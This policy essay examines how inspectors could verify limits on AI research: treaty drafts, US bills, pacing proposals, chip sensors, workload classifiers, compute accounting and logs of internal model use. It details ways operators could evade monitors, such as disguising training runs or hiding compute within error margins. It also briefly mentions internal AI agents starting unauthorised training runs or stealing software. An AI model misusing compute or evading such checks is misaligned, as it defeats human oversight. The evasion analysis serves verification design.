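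The easiest part of the ban to check applies to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which remain legal under monitoring. Inspectors would confirm that each run uses only approved methods, such as those on a published list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

Inspectors can compare the code of a run with such a list, so they don't need to detect when a method is invented or judge what a researcher intended. This gives the rule a much clearer boundary. A compliant run also contains few secret methods for inspectors to steal, although its training data would still need protection. Compiling the list is hard because a developer would have to either disclose its best current methods or give them up. The check also misses any idea that nobody uses in a monitored run. A party could develop better methods in runs below 10²² FLOP, keep them secret,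 and use them after leaving the treaty.

Inference is a bigger gap. The draft's inspectors first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and running existing ones is legal. But AI systems that do research are also existing models being run. MIRI acknowledged that if AI could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive measures than the draft contains. A year later, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully automated its research, but both were close enough to substantial automation that a treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls from the start.

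### One experiment, several purposes

Any rule that treats kinds of research differently is hard to apply, because the same experiment can serve safety, product work and capability. The problem Anthropic gave its agents, having a weak model supervise a stronger one, is a safety question because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But a method that lets a strong model learn well from poor supervision could also help a developer train better models wherever good answers are scarce. Similarly, code that halves the cost of running a model can lower customers' bills, but it can also double the number of AI systems a company can afford to run as researchers.

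An inspector who sorted experiments by purpose would depend on what the researchers say their purpose is. Sorting by method doesn't separate safety experiments from capability experiments, because both kinds of team train small models, change one thing and compare scores. An experiment's result is more informative, but it comes too late for a rule meant to prevent the experiment.

Even with complete and honest records, an inspector may be unable to tell whether a developer has complied with a limit on capability research. Suppose the limit is 50% of research compute, and a developer labels 30% of its compute as capability work, 30% as safety and 40% as product work. The developer complies if only the work labeled as capability counts. But if half of the safety work and half of the product work also improve capability, and the inspector counts everything that contributes to it, the share is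 30 + 15 + 20 = 65%, which is over the limit.

The parties therefore have to agree in advance how to count mixed work. If they go by developers' labels, developers have a reason to relabel work as safety research. Counting all mixed work against the limit closes that loophole but discourages safety research, because doing more of it leaves a developer less allowance for everything else. A full count probably suits rival states better, because it doesn't rely on good faith. Labels might be enough for a domestic regulator that can demand documents and question staff.

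### Pacing by moving resources

The boundary problem is especially awkward for proposals to "pace" AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but left open when or how to use it.

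In August, IFP identified three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. It found empirical support for the first claim, but thought the other two relied more on qualitative arguments. It also objected that "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different policies, and offered its own definition.

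Under IFP's definition, policymakers would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from those activities to safety or to wider use of AI. Safety includes making society more resilient as well as making models safer. Wider use includes serving more customers and building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. IFP notes that AI could still improve much faster under such pacing than it does today.

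The conditional form has a political advantage. People who doubt that automation will speed up progress much can accept a threshold they never expect anyone to cross, while people who fear runaway acceleration get a commitment before it happens.

The definition is not yet complete enough for inspectors to use as a rule. IFP leaves open which activities it should cover, such as research above a certain speed or research on particular capabilities. An inspector would also need to know how much of its resources a developer has to move to other work. A hypothetical rule could fill these gaps by requiring a developer to move 20% of its research chips to other work once agents complete more than half of its research tasks without human help. To check whether agents had passed that threshold, an inspector would need the developer's internal records and an agreed definition of a task. Without that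 definition, the developer could change the percentage by splitting large tasks into small ones.

Checking whether a developer has moved its resources is no easier. Chips moved from training to inference could still be running AI researchers, and chips moved to safety could be improving capability. An inspector can confirm the move only if somebody recorded where the resources were before, so monitoring has to start well before anyone crosses the threshold. It would help if, as IFP recommends, developers shared information about the automation of their research, and government and industry worked together to prototype verification technology, including a fully verifiable data centre.

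### Bans that depend on a legal definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 to forbid the most dangerous AI systems outright. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill includes penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. An inspector could apply some of the bill's definitions much more easily than others.

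The clearest rule in the Sanders bill is the one for its temporary pause on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's summary defines advanced systems as those trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, which is the EU's threshold as well. Inspectors could check this with the methods they would use for any declared run. The threshold is ten times as high as the one in MIRI's draft ban. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly published models, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. New runs of that size would be illegal under MIRI's draft but fall outside the pause.

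The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Those rules would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Both steps suit a model with a clear start and release, but a developer that kept improving a model for its own researchers might not need final approval for years.

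The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which Stan describes as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. To compare a system with humans, an inspector would need a list of tasks, a choice of average people or experts as the baseline, and a rule for combining the scores. Nobody can safely test directly for the ability to destroy humanity, so inspectors would have to infer it from related skills such as hacking. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. Inspectors would then have to try modifying the model themselves and decide how much effort still counts as easy.

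For automated research, the most important definition is of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes it as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to deceive humans and the capacity to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system that showed any of the six.

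This wording applies even to models that a developer never releases, and because it concerns what a model can do, an inspector could test the model without following the research in detail. But it is very unclear which systems would qualify. Programs that automatically tune training settings might already qualify if automating any part of AI research is enough, while no known system qualifies if all of it must be automated. "Greatly accelerate" also needs a specific speedup and a baseline to measure it against. The evidence available in late 2026 could support a finding that some models qualify or that none do, depending on whether an inspector looked at single coding tasks or at research from end to end.

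The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies have already developed. The article is a hostile opinion piece, but its conclusion is a fair reading of the wording it quotes. The new department could write more exact standards later, and inspectors would need them before their first visit.

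Casar has since called for a narrower law. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject might win Republican votes. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the broader bill. Reason notes that the broader bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. Representative Ro Khanna, another Democrat, has a bill that would temporarily ban "recursive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

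Recursive self-improvement is hard to define because the obvious definitions cover either nothing or nearly everything. Anthropic's strict sense, which requires full autonomy, would exempt any developer that kept one person involved. The looser sense, in which AI only has to help, would put every frontier developer in breach. Lawmakers could set a threshold in between, for example by requiring humans to steer or contribute to at least half of a developer's code changes. That threshold is clear, but a company could meet it by having staff approve changes they had barely read, so an inspector would still have to judge how much the humans had really contributed.

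### Broad rules and narrow rules

A broad rule requires inspectors to make fewer judgements. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 experiments and 10 of them break a narrow ban on dangerous research. An inspector who recognises 90% of the forbidden experiments and wrongly flags only 5% of the permitted ones will find 9 violations and make about 50 false accusations. Between rival states, that many false accusations could destroy an agreement faster than cheating would. A cap on the size of training runs avoids most such disputes because inspectors don't have to decide what a run is for.

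A broad rule also stops much harmless work. A low cap on compute would prevent a company from training a large model for medicine as well as one for AI research, unless the agreement made an exception. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, objected to the Sanders–Casar proposal as too broad when its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far.

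IFP also tends to favour narrow rules. Its criteria for near-term policy include targeting only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slowing the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and keeping costs low in case the risks never materialise. It also wants to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, which is a problem for any domestic ban that foreign rivals can ignore. But IFP's remaining criterion, to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, can favour a broad rule. Inspectors enforcing a narrow rule have to read research and judge its purpose, which gives them far more access and discretion than counting chips does.

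States that distrust each other will probably have to start with broad rules and add exceptions where inspectors can check them. MIRI's draft treaty does this for chips. At first it gives inspectors continuing physical access while the parties develop tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips. The more precisely those mechanisms can control what a chip does, the more safe uses the treaty can permit and the fewer inspections it needs.

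## Checking what known chips are doing

Whatever rule the parties choose, the verifier has to find out what the chips at declared sites are doing. Researchers designed the available tools, including chip counting, workload classification, recomputation and compute accounting, for large training runs. Most of these tools give weaker evidence about research than about training runs.

### Counting and sealing the chips

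As with a declared training run, inspectors first count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and impossible to run continuously. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest cameras like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites. These cameras show signs of tampering, and inspectors check them in person. Inspectors could also visit a data centre during construction to check for hidden rooms that could hold extra chips.

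The operator then declares what the chips do. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires operators to switch off any chips that inspectors can't check well enough, and inspectors keep confirming that those chips stay off. This gives operators a strong reason to make their sites easy to check.

The draft also allows limits on how fast chips can exchange data, so that a site can run models but not train large ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text a model reads and writes, but not the updates chips exchange in a large training run. Such limits may slow reinforcement learning less than they slow pretraining.

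### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared sites do any other large-scale work? And does anyone have large undeclared sites, which inspectors would have to search for separately? A verification scheme is only about as strong as its worst answer to these questions, because a cheater will probably exploit that weakness.

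They then describe six layers of evidence. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions on its own, so a verifier that used several could still answer the questions if one failed.

| Layer | What the verifier gets | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that each chip ran | The security holds against the chips' owner, and the verifier trusts whoever designed and made them |
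| Network taps | A sample of the data that chips send each other | Both sides trust the taps, and the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw and other physical measurements, compared with reruns of declared work | Both sides trust the sensors and the chips used for reruns, and small unexplained amounts don't matter |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Enough people know about a violation that one of them will report it |
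| Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | The people who know can't all lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence from informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies can learn about a programme that its owner is trying to keep secret |

The chips' own records would be the most detailed evidence but also the hardest to trust. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. If existing AI chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at the price of an H100 would cost about $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be attached to existing chips as separate devices, although the most thorough taps would need redesigned networking hardware. A verifier might need one device per chip, or millions in total, to keep the margin of error small.

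The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology. They work because many people know about a large project. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini report lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could shrink those numbers. The people who remained would include managers and data-centre staff, some of whom might know little about what the AI agents were working on.

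Scale is a bigger problem for verifying limits on research. The six layers are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and the sensors could miss smaller jobs that fall within their margin of error. Focusing on large jobs is reasonable for a limit on large training runs, since it keeps inspectors away from small businesses and home computers, but research experiments can be far smaller.

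### Telling training from inference

Workload classification can show what kind of work a chip is doing without revealing the model, data or code. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well this works using nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the amount of data moving in and out. The researchers took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop part to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then built a random forest, a program that takes the most common answer from hundreds of simple decision trees, to detect whether a chip was training a model.

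The program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. Training stands out partly because it uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Both process the text, but training also involves working out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing.

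Rahman and Tajdari also played attacker and defender over five rounds, disguising training as other work and then teaching the classifier to recognise the disguises. The classifier's average accuracy was 92.2% on types of disguise it had not seen. Its accuracy was lowest, at 43–87%, when the attacker had studied the previous version of the classifier. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, because the traffic between the chips is hard to conceal. This makes the classifier more promising for detecting large runs than for detecting experiments on single chips.

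These results assume the readings are genuine, but the operator's own software collects them and could falsify them. A verifier would therefore need chips that protect the readings from tampering. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that this protection doesn't exist yet.

A verifier could use its own sensor instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, the successor to the H100. They recorded five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the current when the chip updated the weights. The classifier still detected at least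 99% of training under three of four new disguises. It detected only 48–88% under the hardest one, but at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that checked for the dip. Somebody has to install the probes, though, and probably stay on site to guard them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe to check whether a chip's current matches the operator's declared work. The method needs only recordings of the permitted work, not examples of cheating. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

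The method depends heavily on the recordings. When Kimpson left one permitted activity, reading a prompt before answering it, out of the recordings, the monitor flagged every instance of it. Other errors in the recordings can make the monitor miss training. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and keep testing the monitor with their own training runs.

One power meter might also cover a whole site. In large-scale training, the chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the sites that counted as innocent in the simulation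 had four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, so the method finds one dominant, synchronised run but treats small training jobs, which are typical of research, as normal.

### Checking the operator's records

Classification can show that a chip is training a model, but not which model or what for. To find that out, inspectors need records that the operator can't alter later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and computes a fingerprint of all the data that passes through. The verifier gets only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later, an inspector can choose fingerprints at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator has changed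 the data, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

As with chips, 3,200 random checks give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard for an operator to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it would not directly detect the work. Additional taps between the chips could help detect it.

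The secure facility then checks the data by recomputation. For inference, it gives the declared model the recorded prompt and compares the new output with the old one. Two honest runs can differ slightly, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes how customers could check an AI provider's work, therefore uses two tests. The fingerprints of the stored records must match exactly, while the recomputed numbers only have to be close:

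‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ τ

Here x is the list of numbers the provider recorded, x′ is the list from the rerun, the double bars denote the overall size of a list, and τ is the largest acceptable difference, which depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. The protocol splits the work into independently checkable blocks, so a verifier can check many at once.

The facility has to protect the operator's secrets without letting the operator fake the result. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and secure the chips while the operator controls everything that leaves the room.

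Rerunning an agent's work takes more records than rerunning a chat. An agent reads files, runs programs and reacts to what they produce, so the facility would need everything the agent had seen up to the step being repeated. Even a perfect match confirms only that the agent did what the records show, so somebody still has to read the work to judge whether the rules allowed it.

### Adding up the chip time

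Recomputation also shows how much chip time each declared job should take, which the verifier needs for compute accounting. Baker and colleagues list three signs of large undeclared work: declared jobs seem to run too slowly, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of that power use looks wrong.

Total power use alone is a poor guide to how much computing took place, because the energy needed for one operation varies. In tests on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that it varied about 25-fold, mainly with the precision of the numbers.

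They used these measurements to calculate the most hidden work that a power record could fail to rule out. Hidden work must add little enough energy to pass as uncertainty about the declared work, and its operations must fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because a chip can perform low-precision operations faster than the kind used to measure its capacity. The bound is cautious, but a schedule the researchers built to test it still hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity.

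If the verifier can also rerun the declared work at known chip settings, and the agreement imposes every other restriction the researchers considered, the bound falls to 5.9%. On a site with 100,000 chips, that equals the capacity of 5,900 chips. If the same bound held for H100s, it would rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days, but not one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Research projects are much smaller. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site can account for 99% of its chip time, which is better than that bound. The other 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, they would reach 10²¹ FLOP in

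10²¹ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500 seconds,

or about 42 minutes. That is roughly the cap under which half of Barnett's innovations would still have been possible. If the operator could account for 99.99% of the time, only ten chips' worth would be missing, but even ten chips would reach 10²¹ FLOP in less than three days.

### Why research is harder to check than a declared run

In a declared training run, thousands of chips do much the same thing for months, so inspectors can learn what its power draw looks like, and rerunning a few random segments gives good evidence about the rest. Research has no typical power draw for inspectors to learn, and a few reruns are not good evidence about the rest of the work.

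When AI systems do the research, much of the computation is inference. A classifier can't distinguish a research agent's work from a customer's request when the two put similar demands on the chips. The text the model processes or the developer's records of who was using the model would distinguish them, but both are much more sensitive than a power reading.

Reinforcement learning is also difficult to identify, because it mixes long stretches of inference with weight updates. Rahman and Tajdari don't list it among the kinds of training in their data, so their 98.2% may not apply to it. IFP is fairly optimistic, citing early evidence that readings from a data centre may be enough to tell pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning apart easily, as long as nobody is trying to hide anything.

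Experiments are also small, varied and short. Kimpson points out that an agreement can make unusual work easy to spot by requiring operators to declare every workload. This requirement suits a site that serves a few models to customers, but a research site runs new programs every day, many of them written by agents. Inspectors would have to record each one in advance or put up with constant alarms.

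Compute accounting has a similar problem, because the verifier has to know how fast a program should run, and a new program has no earlier runs to compare against. Experiments also crash, wait for data and leave chips idle. Even an honest operator probably could not explain all of its missing chip time, so the parties would have to agree on how much unexplained time to tolerate.

### What to do with an alarm

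When violations are rare, most of a classifier's alarms are false, as they are for inspectors enforcing a narrow ban. Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which 10 are forbidden, and a classifier correctly classifies 99% of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It will flag about 10 forbidden jobs and about 100 permitted ones, so only about 10 of its 110 flags will be correct. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06%, it would raise about 316 flags a day, of which still only about 10 would be correct.

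The flags would still save the inspector a lot of work. An inspector who chose jobs at random would have to examine about 2,600 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one forbidden job. By examining the 110 flagged jobs, the inspector would find nearly all ten. But a classifier this accurate for forbidden research is hypothetical. Existing classifiers separate training from inference, while a rule on research might allow some of each and forbid the rest.

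Inspectors also need a way to follow up an alarm without accusing anyone. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to further inquiries but doesn't establish a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, then a focused investigation. If doubts remain, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks or a pause in the use of the chips.

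False alarms also add up across a large site. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very few for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips with a probe each would raise about 11,000 an hour. The test was too short to measure the rate precisely. A verifier could reduce false alarms by ignoring any that didn't appear on many chips at once. That would work well for a large training run, which should set off thousands of probes together, but it would miss an experiment on eight chips.

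### How ready the tools are

IFP cites an optimistic estimate that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Their evidence so far comes from small tests. Gargiulo and Kulp used one H200 chip. Kimpson also used one, with a test model of only 168 million parameters. Kimpson and colleagues tested the site-wide meter only on simulated data. None of these studies monitored a working AI research site.

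Larger trials have started, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two. Amodo, the hardware engineering firm that hosted the chips for both H200 studies, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to break the system, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

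IFP proposes a much bigger programme, an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI industry. The consortium would decide what governments and companies most need to verify and by when, and would fund the work. If the leading developers agreed on a list of claims to verify, that would show which checks they were prepared to accept, though the consortium wouldn't prove that any particular tool works.

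The consortium would also organise hardware testbeds, where researchers could tamper with equipment and break it. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. A successful trial on a testbed would show that a sensor or protocol works on current hardware and withstands its developers' own attempts to defeat it.

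An adversarial contest would be a harder test of verification tools because participants would have a real incentive to beat them. Each team would get a small cluster and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. However, IFP warns that a contest can't reproduce what the best state agencies would do.

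The contest could also expose rules that nobody can check. One mock rule that IFP suggests would allow reinforcement learning only if its aim is to make a model better aligned with human intentions. IFP thinks this may be impossible to verify in principle, even with a trusted AI system judging each job. A rule that allowed safety research but banned capability research would raise much the same difficulty.

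The last stage would be a fully verifiable data centre, which would show whether the tools work together at a realistic site and at an acceptable cost. Intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers would try to defeat it. Some of IFP's plans for the site focus on inference, but a pilot that only served customers would show little about verifying limits on research. The pilot would also need to run agents, reinforcement learning and large numbers of short experiments.

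IFP expects that governments would have to rely on intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, if they wanted a reliable international agreement before these tools were ready.

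## Checking how a developer uses its own models

A verifier has to check internal deployment to find out whether a model is answering a customer or helping to build its successor, because checks on the chips can't show this. The evidence is mainly records of who asked which model to do what.

### Why internal use matters

Policymakers have mostly concentrated on released models, which can affect large numbers of people. But a model that speeds up work on its successor may have its largest effect before it is released, or even if it never is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the company with the best automated researchers gets further ahead and has less reason to share them. Stix and colleagues expect that some of the most capable systems may only ever be used in-house.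 A rule that takes effect at release would not apply to those systems.

An internal version may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get, so tests of the released model can be a poor guide to what staff are using. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, set rules for who may use which system, create a board and a team to oversee this, and work with governments to plan for emergencies. They also want companies to describe each system to selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. The access rules and advance descriptions would be the most useful to a verifier, who could compare them with what staff later did.

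A two-day workshop of 20 experts led to a shorter list the same month, April 2025. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose four safeguards for developers:

- Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work.
- Detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
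- Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
- Secure their critical software against theft by outsiders, staff and the AI systems themselves.

Developers should have the first two in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when giving up the agents would reduce a developer's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have reached it. Its research staff reported in March 2026 that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, so losing AI would reduce their output by three quarters. Any multiple above two would probably meet the definition.

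The four safeguards would require a developer to keep track of what its agents are doing, and a verifier could then ask for the same records. None of them limits how fast the developer can use AI to improve AI.

### What existing laws make visible

When Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper, the American and British government institutes that test AI models had no way to track the models developers used internally. Several laws have since covered internal use, but they deal more with risk assessments and accidents than with research.

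California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, treats release and internal use separately. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model that stays in-house needs no such report. The duties for internal use apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and how they review those risks before they use a model in-house "extensively", a term the law doesn't define.

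New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirement for summaries of internal risk matches California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In the EU, many duties come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The incident deadlines for New York and the EU in the table come from Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026).

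| Law | What the developer reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, and whether internal use was involved | The same office; an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
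| RAISE Act | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the regulator |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, and whether internal use was involved | The same office | Within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The European AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

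A regulator could not learn from the American summaries how much research a model had done. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, serious crimes or loss of control. A model that doubled the speed of AI research would meet that definition only if the developer judged that it also raised one of these risks. The law also does not require developers to list their internal models or the dates when staff began using them. A 60-day wait could start and finish between two quarterly summaries.

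New York could eventually require more, because the amended act gives the financial regulator broad rulemaking power, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the audit covered internal use, an auditor could compare a company's statements about it with the company's records, but an annual audit would come long after a short wait had ended.

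The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that this exempts a model it uses only for its own research. A regulator could reply that the words describe a stage before sale, and that a model with no planned sale isn't in that stage. For models the Act does cover, the code of practice also ties its schedule for evaluators' access to release. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release, and using independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it is similarly safe or safer than an earlier one.

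SB 53 can make a voluntary promise binding. Kodama and Chen note that developers must comply with their own published frameworks and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic put a waiting period in its framework, California could fine it for breaking the promise, and staff in the state who reported the breach would have legal protection. But Anthropic could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

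### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) makes the most concrete proposal for limiting internal use. It outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this period substantially. Developers would also have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block the training or the internal use.

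Anthropic adopted a shorter wait itself, as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research to improve later models. It may lengthen the period over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

An older name for this idea is a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines an N-month lag as a rule that only models at least N months old, or no more capable than the developer's N-month-old models, may do AI research. It contrasts this with a freeze, which permanently caps the capability of models that do research.

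Requiring a developer to wait before using a new model to work on future models avoids the problem of defining recursive self-improvement. Inspectors don't need to decide how autonomous a research project is, because the developer can automate as much as it likes with older models. They need to establish whether a model is new enough to need a wait, when its wait began, which model handled each internal request, and whether the request was for work on a future model.

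### When the clock starts

Anthropic's promise applies to the first 14 days after training ends. With continuous reinforcement learning, training may not end for months, and staff can use each checkpoint in the meantime. Read literally, the promise doesn't cover those checkpoints, although Anthropic presumably didn't mean to leave them out.

The parties could close this gap by setting a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. When the developer saved a checkpoint that it might later use for research, it would send the verifier a fingerprint of the weights, which reveals nothing useful about them. The verifier would record the date. Staff and agents could do research only with checkpoints registered at least 60 days earlier. Because the developer couldn't produce newer weights that matched an old fingerprint, it couldn't pass off a new model as an old one. Inspectors would not have to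 decide when training had finished.

This rule would also delay harmless changes. If the developer found that a permitted model leaked passwords and retrained it slightly to fix this, the corrected model would have new weights, so the developer would have to wait another 60 days to use it. The parties would probably want an exception for small repairs, but then somebody would have to test whether a repair had also made the model better at research.

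If the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", the parties also need to choose what to compare each model with. Suppose "significantly" means at least 20% better on some test, and a developer improves its model by 4.5% every week. No weekly version is significantly better than the one before it, but after ten weeks the model is about 55% better than at the start (1.045¹⁰ ≈ 1.55). Inspectors should therefore compare each version with the last model that completed a wait. Under SB 53, by contrast, each developer's own framework describes how it decides when a model is substantially modified.

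Anthropic's wording also leaves it unclear whether a new Claude model would advance the frontier, and so have to wait, if it were better than every earlier Claude model but worse than a competitor's.

### Which model is answering

To check compliance, a verifier needs a record of every internal request. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log that would provide this, although they designed it mainly to show how much computing a company uses for research. For each block of internal inference, the company would record the user's access key, the type of chip, the time, the model and the number of tokens. The log would also show whether the output later became training data and link to any research jobs the model launched. If the company keeps transcripts, it would attach them. An outside auditor would check the log.

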